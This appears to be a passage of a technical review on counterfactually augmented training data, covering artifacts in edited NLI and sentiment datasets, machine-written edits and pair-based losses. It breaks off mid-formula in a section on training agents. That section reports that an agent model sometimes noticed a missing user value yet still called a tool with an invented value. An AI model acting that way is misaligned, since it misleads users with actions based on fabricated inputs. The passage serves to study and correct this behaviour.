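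Pretraining may also increase the share of the robust signal that edits have to cover. A network that already relies little on spurious features resembles the linear classifier with a small *k*, for which the break-even share 1/(1 + *k*) is close to 1. If *k* is 1/9, for example, edits must cover more than 90% of the robust signal for the pairs to do better than ordinary data. This is only an analogy, but it would explain how the same inference edits could leave BERT's accuracy on MNLI about the same and lower RoBERTa's.

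## Inspecting the edits: artifacts removed and artifacts added

In the linear models, pairing breaks the link between the label and whatever editors leave unchanged. Researchers have checked this on real data by counting words in the edited texts and by training classifiers that see only part of each example. The pairs weakened several old artifacts, but the editors' habits strengthened others.

### Hypotheses that no longer reveal the label

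Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM on inference hypotheses without their premises and tested it on three kinds of sentence pair:

| Training hypotheses | Unedited pairs | Pairs with an edited premise | Pairs with an edited hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 ordinary | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 |
| 8,300 ordinary | 60.2 | 20.5 | 46.6 |
| 8,300 from CAD, seeds and edits | 44.0 | 25.8 | 43.2 |
| 6,600 from CAD, edits only | 32.4 | 35.1 | 33.4 |
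| None (always guesses the most common label) | 34.7 | 34.6 | 34.6 |

The fall from 69.0% to 44.0% is partly due to a training set 60 times smaller. With training sets of the same size, the drop is still large, from 60.2% to 44.0%.

This happens because the premise edits put each original hypothesis under all three labels, so the classifier cannot use the hypothesis to predict the label.

The 15.4% in the first row is far below chance because of how the edits are labeled. When the classifier guesses a hypothesis's original label, it gets both premise edits wrong, since neither has that label, and when it guesses another label, it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy on edited premises should therefore be half its error rate on the originals, or (100 − 69.0)/2 = 15.5%.

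The classifier trained on CAD still beats guessing by 9 points on unedited pairs. Kaushik and colleagues attribute this to the seed examples, because accuracy fell to 32.4% without them. But in the full dataset each seed hypothesis appears equally often under all three labels, so it can't teach the classifier to favour any label. The remaining signal must come from the hypotheses that editors rewrote. Leaving out the seeds probably hides this signal, because each original hypothesis then appears only under its two new labels, which trains the classifier against the old associations.

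The words that editors inserted most often show the same pattern. "No" is among the top ten insertions for both kinds of hypothesis edit that produce a contradiction, and for no other kind. "Old" is in the top ten only when the new label is neutral, much as SNLI's original writers had added unsupported details to make a sentence neutral. The premise edits counteracted such habits. Editors often inserted "sleeping" when they changed a premise to turn a contradiction into an entailment, presumably because many contradictory hypotheses said that someone was asleep.

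### Balancing two labels out of three

Román Jaimes kept every hypothesis fixed and wrote only one new premise for each. In SNLI, "nobody is" appears only in contradictions. In the edited test set, the hypotheses that contain it are split evenly between contradictions and entailments. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 61.6% on ordinary examples and 49.3% on the edited set, with a contrast consistency of zero.

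Román Jaimes describes the 49.3% as close to the 41.7% that always guessing the most common label would achieve. A better comparison is 50%, the most any hypothesis-only classifier can score here, because it gives both members of a pair the same label. The classifier was therefore right about one member of nearly every pair. The design guarantees zero consistency for any hypothesis-only classifier.

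Adding one new premise per hypothesis also can't balance three labels. Hypotheses containing "Nobody is" are still never neutral. Those containing "tall human", which were always neutral in SNLI, would still be neutral half the time, although only a sixth of the edited set is neutral. Kaushik and colleagues' design avoids this by giving each hypothesis all three labels.

### Genre words and mild correlations

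For film reviews, the clearest change was in which words a linear SVM weighted most heavily. Words like "horror" and "romantic" ranked high when Kaushik and colleagues trained it on either the original or the revised reviews, but not when they combined the two sets. The SVM trained on the combined set was 83.7% accurate on original reviews, only slightly below the 85.1% it reached after training on the same number of ordinary reviews.

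A list of top-ranked words can miss weaker artifacts. In their 2021 paper, Gardner and colleagues therefore tested every word with the statistic

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of times the word appears, *p̂* is the share of those appearances with a given label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. With two labels, a word that is positive in 60% of 100 appearances has a *z* of 2, which could be chance once you test thousands of words. The same 60% over 10,000 appearances gives a *z* of 20.

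In SNLI, this test picked out very common words that are slightly skewed toward one label, such as "for" and "to" toward neutral. These skews affect models too. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words as input. It assigned each label a higher probability when the word had a high *z* score for that label than when the word had a low one, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Single words are strange input for such a model, so these sizes are only a rough guide. Still, an inspection that looks only for words like "nobody" will miss many of these slighter skews.

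### Six edit types

Joshi and He asked what a model learns from each kind of edit. They used grammatical rules to sort the edits into six types:

| Edit type | What the editor changes | Example | Number in the SNLI data, with seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemantic | A short phrase, leaving the rest of the sentence structure alone | "saw" → "had just met" | 2,760 |
| Lexical | A few words, each for another of the same part of speech | "swimming" → "running" | 1,568 |
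| Insertion | Adds words or a short phrase | "the man" → "the tall man" | 1,462 |
| Deletion | Removes words or a short phrase | "the lazy person" → "the person" | 562 |
| Quantifier | A number or amount | "many children" → "three children" | 344 |
| Negation | Adds or removes a negation | "is fetching" → "is not fetching" | 200 |

The three largest types make up 84% of the total. For each of these three, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 seed examples and 700 edits of that type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on ordinary SNLI examples in similar number. They then tested each model on seeds and edits of every type. The scores are averages over five runs:

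| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Compared with training on ordinary data, training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by more than 4 points but lowered it on lexical edits by more than 7. The theory of partial edits predicts this pattern. Accuracy on negation fell further, by 14 points, but that test has only 80 examples, so the drop amounts to about 11 of them.

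There are exceptions. The model trained on resemantic edits handled lexical edits, insertions and deletions better than the model trained on ordinary data. Joshi and He explain this by how broad the resemantic type is, since replacing a phrase covers much of what replacing a word does. Yet the same model did slightly worse than the ordinary-data model on resemantic edits themselves. Training on insertions also helped with deletions, which makes sense because a deletion is an insertion in reverse, and the model trains on both members of each pair.

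### How stable is the loss on unfamiliar edits?

The five runs in the table used the same 1,400 examples with different random starting points. Joshi and He also redrew the examples five times and report that most trends held. The advantage on familiar edit types remained, but much of the harm on unfamiliar types disappeared. In the table, models trained on one edit type beat those trained on ordinary data in only 4 of 15 tests on other types. When both kinds of training data were redrawn, they did so in 11 of 15.

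Redrawing the examples changed the results most for the model trained on lexical edits. It had scored below the model trained on ordinary data on all five unfamiliar edit types, and with the new examples it scored higher on all five. Some of these margins are smaller than the variation between draws, so they don't show that lexical edits help, but the reversal shows that the earlier losses may have depended on one unlucky sample. The model trained on insertions still did worse than the one trained on ordinary data, scoring 71.1% against 75.1% on lexical edits and 57.8% against 66.8% on negation.

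Next, Joshi and He trained on 7,000 examples, only a tenth of which were edits. The model trained with insertions then scored 80.4% on lexical edits, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on ordinary data. The benefit on insertions also shrank to less than a point. Both changes are about what one would expect from the linear model, in which unedited features keep 80% of their original link to the label when a tenth of the dataset is edited copies.

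Transfer between edit types was better on BoolQ. Models trained on BoolQ edits alone did no better than random guessing, so Joshi and He replaced 683 of the 9,427 training questions with edits of one type. The resulting models beat those trained on the ordinary data in 10 of 12 tests on edit types they had not been trained on. Training with lexical edits raised accuracy on quantifier edits from 61.0% to 70.8%. It also gave higher accuracy on resemantic edits than training with resemantic edits did (80.8% against 75.6%). The two losses both came from training with negation edits, which lowered accuracy by about 2 points on lexical and resemantic edits.

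A model trained on one edit type usually does best on that type. Whether it does worse on the other types than a model trained on ordinary data depends on the edit type, the sample and the share of edits in the training data. Only models trained on insertions into SNLI hypotheses and premises do consistently worse, and only when insertions make up half of the data.

### Mixing edit types

Since each edit type helps most with its own kind of change, a mixture should do better on new text. Joshi and He started with 700 seeds and 700 insertions, then added one edit type at a time, keeping the total at 1,400. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the number of types grew. With all six types, the model was more accurate than one trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

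This result looks stronger because the starting point was insertions, which transferred worst of the three types tested. Replacing some of them with almost anything else might have helped. Separating the effect of variety from the effect of having fewer insertions would require adding the types in several different orders.

*Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) avoids that problem, though with machine-written edits. It divided edited questions into groups by how much the edit had changed, trained a model on each group, and compared these specialists with a model trained on all the edits. The general model nearly matched the best specialist on each group's own test, so in this case training on varied edits sacrificed little accuracy on any one kind.

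The editing task can encourage people to make more varied edits than they would on their own. In *CORE* (2022), workers who edited inference sentences saw a few retrieved sentences and could borrow words from them. These workers relied less on easy devices such as negations and antonyms than workers who saw no retrieved sentences.

### Negation and word overlap

Joshi and He worried most about negation. They counted the labels of all hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't". Among these, contradiction was the most common label in the seed data, and its share was even higher in CAD.

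Premise edits can't have caused this, because they pair each hypothesis equally often with each of the three labels. The increase has to come from hypothesis edits, where inserting "no" is a quick way to produce a contradiction. CAD made words like "no" more informative about the label but hypotheses less informative overall, which is consistent with the hypothesis-only classifier's lower accuracy.

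Two tests show the effect on RoBERTa. The first adds "and false is not true" to the end of MNLI hypotheses, an irrelevant edit because the phrase is always true. The second uses MNLI examples that have a negation in the hypothesis but are not contradictions.

| Test | Ordinary SNLI examples | CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Added phrase "and false is not true" | 57.5 | 49.6 |
| Negated hypotheses that are not contradictions | 63.3 | 55.7 |

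Some of these losses may have little to do with negation. Joshi and He's RoBERTa lost 3.8 points on MNLI as a whole when trained on CAD, about half of either difference here. The scores also varied by about 4 points between runs in three of the four cells.

Huang and colleagues had also found that CAD did worse than the seeds alone on the test with the added phrase. They could only "speculate" that the edits had strengthened the association between negation and contradiction, and Joshi and He's label counts provided evidence that they had. The agreement makes the result more credible for this dataset, but it is little evidence about other edited datasets, because both teams used Kaushik and colleagues' edits, the same model and the same test phrase.

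Word overlap is a second shortcut. In SNLI, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words is likely to be entailed. Joshi and He found that, among hypotheses with more than 90% of their words in the premise, the share of entailments was higher in CAD than in the seeds.

When a minimal edit deletes an unsupported detail from a neutral hypothesis, it will often make the hypothesis an entailment and also remove words that the premise lacks. For example, one hypothesis described a woman washing dishes in the river "while camping", but the premise did not mention camping. The editor deleted those two words, which had both effects.

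It is less clear that this hurt the models. Joshi and He tested them on examples from HANS, an inference test, in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it. An example would be the premise "The lawyer thanked the judge" with the hypothesis "The judge thanked the lawyer". Both the model trained on CAD and the one trained on ordinary data scored below 10%. Scores that low can hardly show whether one model relies on overlap more than the other. Huang and colleagues saw scores below 3% on the same kind of example and did not analyse them further.

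### The same problem in other data

Edits to abusive posts introduced a similar artifact. Sen and colleagues compared edits that change the core of the abuse, such as a gendered word or an identity term, with edits that change something more general, such as adding a negation. Edited posts made up a fifth of each training set. On HateCheck, BERT models trained on the first kind of edit wrongly flagged harmless posts most often, for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, training on a mixture of both kinds reduced these errors without lowering F1. The ranking was less clear on posts from another source.

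Edits can also add artifacts to the data used to build reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) warns that an edit meant to change one quality of an answer can accidentally change others. For example, adding a missing fact also makes an answer longer. If the better answer in most pairs is also the longer one, length becomes a new spurious feature.

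Similar artifacts can be even stronger in inference data written by language models. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI correctly classified 72% of SNLI hypotheses and 88% of those written by GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote these hypotheses from scratch, so the comparison doesn't measure artifacts in edits.

### Fewer new phrases

An edited sentence repeats most of its seed, so CAD contains less varied language than the same number of ordinary examples. Huang and colleagues counted the distinct words and word sequences in their three training sets:

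| Length of sequence | 1,700 seeds | 8,300 CAD examples | 8,300 ordinary examples | CAD as a share of ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 3,500 | 4,800 | 6,200 | 77% |
| Two words | 13,000 | 21,600 | 30,400 | 71% |
| Three words | 19,900 | 36,300 | 52,300 | 69% |
| Four words | 21,500 | 42,500 | 60,200 | 71% |

Adding 6,600 edits to the seeds roughly doubled the number of distinct four-word sequences, to about 70% of the number in ordinary examples. Each edit added about three new sequences on average.

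These counts measure wording, not the variety of robust features that editors changed. Changing "two" to "three" in a hundred sentences adds hundreds of new sequences but teaches a model about only one kind of difference. A single new word can introduce a distinction that was absent from the seeds.

### Can a classifier tell which texts people edited?

If edited texts are recognisable, a model could keep its old shortcuts and simply reverse them for edited texts. Kaushik and colleagues considered this risk and trained classifiers to separate originals from edits:

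| Classifier | Film reviews | Inference pairs, premise edited | Inference pairs, hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses the larger group | 50.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| SVM | 67.4 | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 69.2 | 66.7 | 66.6 |
| BERT | 77.3 | 64.8 | 69.7 |

BERT recognised edited reviews fairly well but did little better than guessing on edited inference examples. One reason may be that reviews are longer, so an editor has many more places to leave signs of editing. Another possible reason is that the words editors left unchanged still hint at the original opinion and can clash with the new one.

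To see what 77.3% makes possible, suppose that 70% of original horror reviews are negative and 70% of their edited copies are positive. Without knowing which are edited, a model learns nothing from the word "horror". With BERT's ability to spot edits, it could guess "negative" for horror reviews that look original and "positive" for those that look edited. If its mistakes about editing are unrelated to the label, it will be right

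0.773 × 0.7 + 0.227 × 0.3 = 61%

of the time. Ordinary training data would give it 70%, so in this example the pairs remove only about half of the shortcut's value. On a site where nobody has edited anything, such a model would go back to treating "horror" as a bad sign.

Kaushik and colleagues did not test whether their sentiment models used this trick. The trick can't have done much harm, because models trained on edited reviews did better on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp in nearly every comparison. A linear SVM couldn't use the trick in this form, since it gives "horror" the same weight whatever else the review contains.

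### Which faults could explain the weak results on MNLI?

These are all measurements of the edited data or of models' responses to particular tests. They don't necessarily explain why CAD failed to beat ordinary examples on MNLI, and some of the faults are poor explanations for that result.

The negation artifact is real but too small to explain the overall loss on MNLI. RoBERTa lost 7.6 points on negated hypotheses that were not contradictions and 3.8 points on MNLI overall. For the first loss to account for the second, such examples would have to make up half of MNLI, but most MNLI hypotheses contain no negation. A stronger link between negation and contradiction should also have helped on negated hypotheses that were contradictions, offsetting some of the loss.

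In Huang and colleagues' experiment, CAD did about as well on MNLI as ordinary data with over 40% more four-word sequences. If variety of wording determined accuracy, CAD should have done clearly worse. Either the extra phrases were of little use on MNLI, or the edits made up for the lower variety in some other way.

The film reviews were the easiest to recognise as edited, but they brought the largest gains on new sources. The inference edits were hard to recognise and brought no gains. This is the opposite of the pattern we would expect if detectable editing limited the gains.

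A narrow range of edits is the most plausible explanation. It fits the better scores on familiar edit types, the rise in MNLI scores as Joshi and He mixed in more types, and the levelling off of CAD's scores with more data. Fan and colleagues also improved results on new sources, by 1.0% to 5.9%, with a training method that discourages models from neglecting unedited features.

Even so, the evidence is indirect, because Joshi and He's six types describe the grammatical form of an edit, while the theory is about which robust features the edit changes. Replacing "swimming" with "running" and replacing "red" with "blue" are both lexical edits, but a model learns different distinctions from them. Adding "three" before "children" and changing "two" to "three" may count as different types, even though both concern number. A direct test would use the same seeds and the same number of edits, vary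 only the range of meanings that editors change, and measure accuracy on MNLI.

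## Experiments with machine-written edits and pair-based training losses

If CAD falls short because editors keep making the same few changes, researchers can have language models write the edits, which is cheaper and may add variety. Alternatively, they can keep the edits and change the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that the classifier also learns from the difference between the two examples in each pair.

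### How the machine editors work

*CORE* retrieves sentences from other texts to guide its edits. Its retriever consists of two BERT networks trained on human edits to match a text with its edited version rather than with paraphrases of the original. Given a negative film review, it searches about 8 million sentences from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews for ones with the opposite verdict. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, then receives the review, keywords from the retrieved sentences, and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers. For a review that begins "It's the worst movie I've ever seen", the retriever found a sentence about a "spectacular production", and GPT-3 used both words in the new version.

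With the retrieved words, GPT-3 made the easiest edit, adding or removing a negation, in about 7% of its inference edits, compared with 15% without them. But nobody checked the new labels before training. In a sample the researchers read later, 41% of the film edits and 40% of the inference edits had the wrong label.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, gave up minimal edits for looser rewrites. They used one copy of GPT-2 trained only on positive film-review sentences and another trained only on negative ones. To reverse a sentence, the copy with the opposite sentiment writes a new one that must reuse the original's main content words. It searches for the text *y* that maximises

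*p*(*y* | *x*) − λ × (number of required words missing from *y*),

where *x* is the opening of the original sentence and λ is a large penalty. One reviewer "can't wait to buy" a game for the PS2 console, and in the rewrite "can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox". In a blind check of 50 rewrites that kept the original's neutral opening, only about half had changed the sentiment. That was still better than two older automatic methods. When the researchers dropped the required words, the rewrites became much less useful for training, so some similarity to the original does seem to matter.

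Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, focused on how to label machine-written edits. They used Polyjuice, a GPT-2 editor, to produce eight types of edit, only some of which change the label. People labelled 100 edits, and a second, pairwise classifier learned from these to label 900 more. It receives the original text, its label and the edited text. Given that "this movie was amazing" is positive, it only has to learn how inserting "supposed to be" affects the label. When choosing which edits to use, the method favours those whose label is uncertain from the edited text alone but much clearer once the classifier also has the original.

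Training on all 1,000 edits reduced RoBERTa's average error on IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Twitter from 15.0% to 10.6%. The original training data came from a different set of film reviews. The comparison model was trained without the edits, so it also had 1,000 fewer examples.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, automated the whole process. They used a classifier to find the words that most affected its prediction, deleted them, and had the language model T5 fill the gaps to suit a new label. They then discarded any edit the classifier did not assign to that label.

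A recent method, iFlip, gives the editor several attempts. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had open models such as OLMo2-7B and Llama 3.3-70B write an edit, which a BERT classifier then labelled. If BERT did not predict the target label, the editor received feedback and tried again, up to five times. The feedback was BERT's confidence, a list of the words that had most affected its prediction, a written critique, or a combination of these.

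### Flip rates and trained accuracy

Papers on machine editors usually report how often an edit flips a classifier's prediction. This turns out to be a poor guide to whether the edits are good training data. Wang and colleagues measured both for film reviews, with OLMo2-7B as the editor in every machine-edited row:

| Source of edits | Predictions flipped (%) | Accuracy on IMDb after training (%) |
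|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | 77.9 |
| FIZLE, a single plain request | 58.5 | 79.9 |
| CGG, a 2025 method that names words to change | 88.5 | 61.4 |
| Causal What-Ifs, a 2025 method with self-review | 89.0 | 91.9 |
| iFlip with confidence feedback | 96.4 | 87.9 |
| iFlip with gradient-based word feedback | 97.6 | 93.1 |
| People | – | 92.7 |

CGG and Causal What-Ifs flipped almost the same share of predictions, but the models trained on their edits scored 30 points apart. The model trained on CGG's edits did much worse than one trained without any edits.

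A flip only means that one classifier's output changed. If BERT associates "horror" with negative reviews, an editor could flip its prediction by changing the genre and leaving the opinion alone. A model trained on the resulting pair would learn the same shortcut. The study didn't test for this directly, but it checked whether edits that worked on BERT also worked on RoBERTa. With confidence feedback, OLMo's edits to SNLI premises flipped 66% of BERT's predictions and only 44% of RoBERTa's. Many of the edits probably worked because of weaknesses specific to BERT.

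iFlip's results on new sources depended heavily on the task. iFlip raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 75.0% to at least 88%. For news topics, OLMo's edits lowered accuracy on BBC articles from 62.8% to below 49%, but several versions raised accuracy by more than 12 points on posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. For inference, no version gained more than 2.5 points on MNLI, and every set of Llama's premise edits lowered the score.

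### Human and machine edits compared

Several of these studies also trained models on the human edits from 2019. The table shows accuracy on new sources:

| Study | Test | No edits | Human edits | Machine edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CORE* | Sentiment, average of three sources | 83.3 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Sentiment, Amazon | 75.0 | 89.5 | 88.0–89.3 |
| Fan and colleagues | Sentiment, average of three sources, RoBERTa | 90.3 | 91.6 | 81.6 and 83.8 |
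| Wen and colleagues | Inference, part of MNLI, BERT-base | 63.0 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Wen and colleagues | Inference, part of MNLI, RoBERTa-large | 80.1 | 81.9 | 82.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Inference, MNLI, hypothesis edits | 34.9 | 52.1 | 33.1–37.4 |

Machine edits did best in CORE's sentiment experiments. CORE's retriever searched a collection that included Yelp, one of the three test sources, but CORE's lead over human edits was larger on the other two. Human edits still gave results about two points better on test reviews that people had edited.

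Wen and colleagues' comparison is less even because they could machine-edit any of 20,000 SNLI examples, whereas human edits existed for only some of them. The machine-edited training set may have done better because it was larger. Its advantage also shrank from 3.4 points with BERT-base to 0.4 with RoBERTa-large.

The low scores in Fan and colleagues' row come from two older programs that delete or replace individual words. RoBERTa performed worse when trained on the seed reviews plus these programs' edits than when trained on the seed reviews alone.

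In the last row, the model trained without edits barely beats guessing among three labels. Training on human edits to hypotheses raised its accuracy by 17 points, so it could learn something from good edits. Almost nothing it learned from the machine edits carried over to MNLI.

### When wrong labels matter

About two fifths of CORE's edits had the wrong label, yet training on them gave better results on new sources than training on human edits. Joshi and He's linear model suggests how this can happen. Suppose that in a share *w* of cases the editor leaves the robust features unchanged, but the copy still gets the opposite label. The spurious feature is unchanged in every copy, so its covariance with the label still cancels exactly. For the robust features, the originals contribute their full covariance and the copies contribute 1 − 2*w* of it. The average across originals and copies is 1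 − *w*, so at *w* = 0.4 the robust features keep 60% of their covariance with the label.

If the spurious feature is as strong as all the robust ones together, the model implies these accuracies on a new source:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 76.0% |
| Pairs with 40% failed edits | 83.7% |
| Pairs with no failed edits | 84.1% |

So failed edits don't necessarily undo the gain, at least when data is unlimited and failures are random. Real datasets are small, and editors probably fail more often on particular kinds of sentence. The two word-replacement programs that made RoBERTa worse also reversed the sentiment less often than Howard and colleagues' rewrites. Failed edits may well be more harmful in practice than the linear model implies.

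The opposite mistake should be worse. If an edit reverses the meaning but the copy keeps the old label, the robust features lose covariance with the label and the spurious feature keeps all of its own. Balashankar and colleagues tested several ways of labelling Polyjuice's edits. These are average error rates on the same four review sources:

| Labels for the edits | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| No edits in training | 15.0 |
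| Same label as the original, except for negations | 16.0 |
| Labels predicted by the existing classifier | 15.3 |
| Labels from the pairwise classifier | 12.8 |
| Labels from the pairwise classifier, with edits chosen for their uncertainty | 10.6 |

Poor labels removed the whole benefit in this experiment because the existing classifier's mistakes carried over into the new training data. iFlip and AutoCAD have the same risk, since both accept an edit when an existing classifier predicts the target label.

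Training still needed varied edits even with better labels. Leaving negation out of the training edits raised the error on negation edits from 2.2% to 11.2%. That was below the 19.1% error of a model trained without any edits, so the other edit types had helped too.

### Training on the direction of an edit

Ordinary training treats the two members of a pair as separate examples and usually shuffles them apart. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) argues that this discards useful information, because the difference between the members indicates which change in the input should change the label.

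Their method represents each text as a list of numbers. Let *x*ᵢ be the original, *x*ⱼ the edited version and *g*ᵢ the gradient of the classifier's output at *x*ᵢ, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. The target direction is *ĝ*ᵢ = *x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ. The gradient supervision loss is

*L*<sub>GS</sub> = 1 − (*g*ᵢ · *ĝ*ᵢ) / (‖*g*ᵢ‖ ‖*ĝ*ᵢ‖).

This loss is 0 when the two directions match, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus this one multiplied by a weight λ.

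If a classifier has a weight of 0.6 on praise and 0.8 on genre, and an edit turns a negative review positive by changing only the praise, then the gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the edit points along (1, 0). The loss is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and it reaches zero only when the weight on genre is zero. The loss would also push the weight on a robust feature toward zero if the editor had left that feature unchanged, so it could make the problem of partial edits worse.

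Teney and colleagues trained small models on Kaushik and colleagues' edits. As a control, they also applied the loss to randomly paired examples:

| New source | Originals only | Originals and edits | With gradient supervision | Same loss, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.6 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 47.4 |
| Twitter | 61.0 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| Yelp | 82.8 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 57.4 |
| MNLI | 46.0 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 45.7 |

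For sentiment, the pair-based loss added an average of 1.5 points to the gain from the edits. The model performed very badly on Amazon and Yelp when reviews were paired at random, so the added gain depended on matching each review with its own edit.

The MNLI result is weaker. Adding edits lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Gradient supervision reversed the drop, but the final score was only 0.8 points above training on the originals alone. Random pairs produced three quarters of the same recovery, so most of it cannot have come from the relation between a text and its edit.

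Teney and colleagues found clearer support for a pair-based loss in experiments on images. They trained a model to list the objects in photographs, using copies from which software had erased an object. On test images with combinations of objects that never occurred in training, the loss raised average precision from 56.0% to 57.7%, compared with 56.1% when the pairs were random.

### Constraints against myopia

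Fan and colleagues designed their method to counter myopia, the neglect of unedited robust features, which gradient supervision could make worse. They add two terms to the ordinary prediction loss *L*<sub>P</sub>:

*L* = *L*<sub>P</sub> + α*L*<sub>IRM</sub> + β*L*<sub>OCD</sub>,

where α and β set the importance of each term.

The first term comes from invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features that predict equally well in different settings, in this case the original texts and the edited texts. The term adds a penalty if multiplying all the model's outputs by a number close to 1 would reduce the loss on either set, because this means the model is too confident or not confident enough on that set. It penalises a model that uses "horror" because the word is associated with opposite labels in the two sets.

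The second term penalises the squared distance between the model's internal representations of the two texts in a pair, excluding the part of each representation that determines the predicted label. This is meant to make the model represent the unedited content the same way in both texts, so that it cannot use accidental differences between them.

In theory, the first term shouldn't correct myopia by itself, because it penalises the use of unedited robust features in the same way. Any benefit probably comes from what the model learned in pretraining, or from features that some editors changed and others left alone.

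The method did help, however. With human edits, it raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on new sentiment sources from 91.6% to 93.0% and on MNLI from 71.0% to 72.7%. The largest improvement, 5.9 points, came with one of the word-replacement programs. That program's edits had lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 90.3% to 81.6%, and the method raised it only to 87.5%, so leaving the edits out would still have been better.

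### Results with equal amounts of data

Most of these comparisons give the model with edits more data than the model without them. Howard and colleagues ran the most careful size-matched comparison. They kept the training set at 8,173 sentences, replaced 2,203 of them with edits, and averaged RoBERTa's accuracy over 30 runs:

| Training data | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences only | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
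| With looser machine rewrites | 78.9 | 94.9 | 91.8 |
| With human edits | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

The average gain was 0.9 points for the machine rewrites and 1.2 for the human edits. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, BERT gained about 4 points on the same kinds of source. RoBERTa is a stronger model with less room to improve, and only about a quarter of its training data was edited, compared with half of BERT's. Even so, the looser machine rewrites did not beat human edits under equal conditions.

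*CORE* reports a much larger advantage. Its edits beat the same number of extra Amazon film reviews by 11 points on average. But those reviews were a poor baseline, because adding them had lowered accuracy on new sources from 83.3% to 75.8%, a strange result for genuine reviews. For inference, *CORE* compared its edits with about 9,000 examples from WaNLI, a dataset made with human supervision. For a model trained on MNLI, *CORE*'s edits raised accuracy on SNLI from 83.8% to 84.3%, and the WaNLI examples raised it to 84.9%. On HANS, which tests for reliance on shared words, *CORE*'s edits did better, with 72.6% against 70.9% for WaNLI.

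No machine editor has convincingly shown a larger gain than the original CAD when training sets are the same size. The evidence for the pair-based losses is stronger on sentiment, because they improve results with the same edits. Teney et al. and Fan et al. both found that their losses widened CAD's lead over an equal number of original reviews. The added gain was usually one or two points with pretrained models, and nobody in these studies tried the losses on a classifier larger than RoBERTa.

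## Training agents on paired states

StateAlign (Lu et al., November 2026) combined edited pairs with pair-based training for agents. Lu and colleagues edited recorded tasks so that a different action became correct, and added a training signal that compares the two members of a pair. They trained five open models this way, ranging from 4 to 14 billion parameters.

### Noticing a gap and acting anyway

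They began by testing Qwen3-8B, the model they analysed most closely, on 300 pairs of states. In each pair, the user had given a value that a tool required in one state and left it out in the other. The model responded four times to each state. When the value was present, the model chose the right function in nearly 98% of responses. When the value was missing, the model noted the omission in its reasoning in 95% of responses but asked the user for the value in only 65%.

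About 10% of the responses that noted the missing value still planned to make the call, either with an invented value or without one. Even when its reasoning ended with a decision to ask or to do something else first, the model made the call 17% of the time. Li and colleagues had found a similar gap between reading and acting in customer service.

### Five states from one recorded task

Lu and colleagues describe a task state by the information the agent has, the operations its tools support, and how much of the task it has finished. They start from a step in a recorded task where an agent called a tool, and edit the conversation or the list of tools to produce five kinds of state:

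| State | Edit | Right action | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Supply everything the call needs | Make the call | 58.7% |
| Value missing | Remove a value the user gave | Ask the user, then make the call | 13.1% |
| Value retrievable | Remove an earlier tool result, or replace an identifier with a description | Look the value up, then make the call | 9.9% |
| No suitable tool | Remove the required tool and its alternatives | Decline | 6.5% |
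| Finished | Add a result that completes the request | Reply without another call | 11.8% |

A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, rewrote the messages. To remove a value, it had to delete everything an agent could use to infer the value and leave the rest unchanged. In the worked example in its instructions, a user asks for tomorrow's weather "in Lyon" for a cycling trip, and the rewritten message leaves out the city. To create a lookup, the model replaced an identifier, such as an order number, with a description, such as a blue standing desk bought on March 3rd. It also invented a search tool, which in this example returned both the desk and a blue desk lamp.

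Only some of these are state pairs in the strict sense. Removing a tool or adding a finished result leaves the user's message unchanged, but deleting "in Lyon" changes the message itself. In all five states, the agent can work out its next step from the conversation and the tool list. In the archive folder example, by contrast, it must think to check the backup log to find the decisive condition.

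The finished dataset had 30,433 examples, 55% of which were linked to a counterpart that required a different action. Every pair matched a ready state with one of the other four states, so no pair contrasted asking the user with looking something up.

### The reward for a whole task

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For a state in which the agent should eventually make the call, the score for a successful attempt is

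*R* = 0.8<sup>*k* − 1</sup> × α × *c*,

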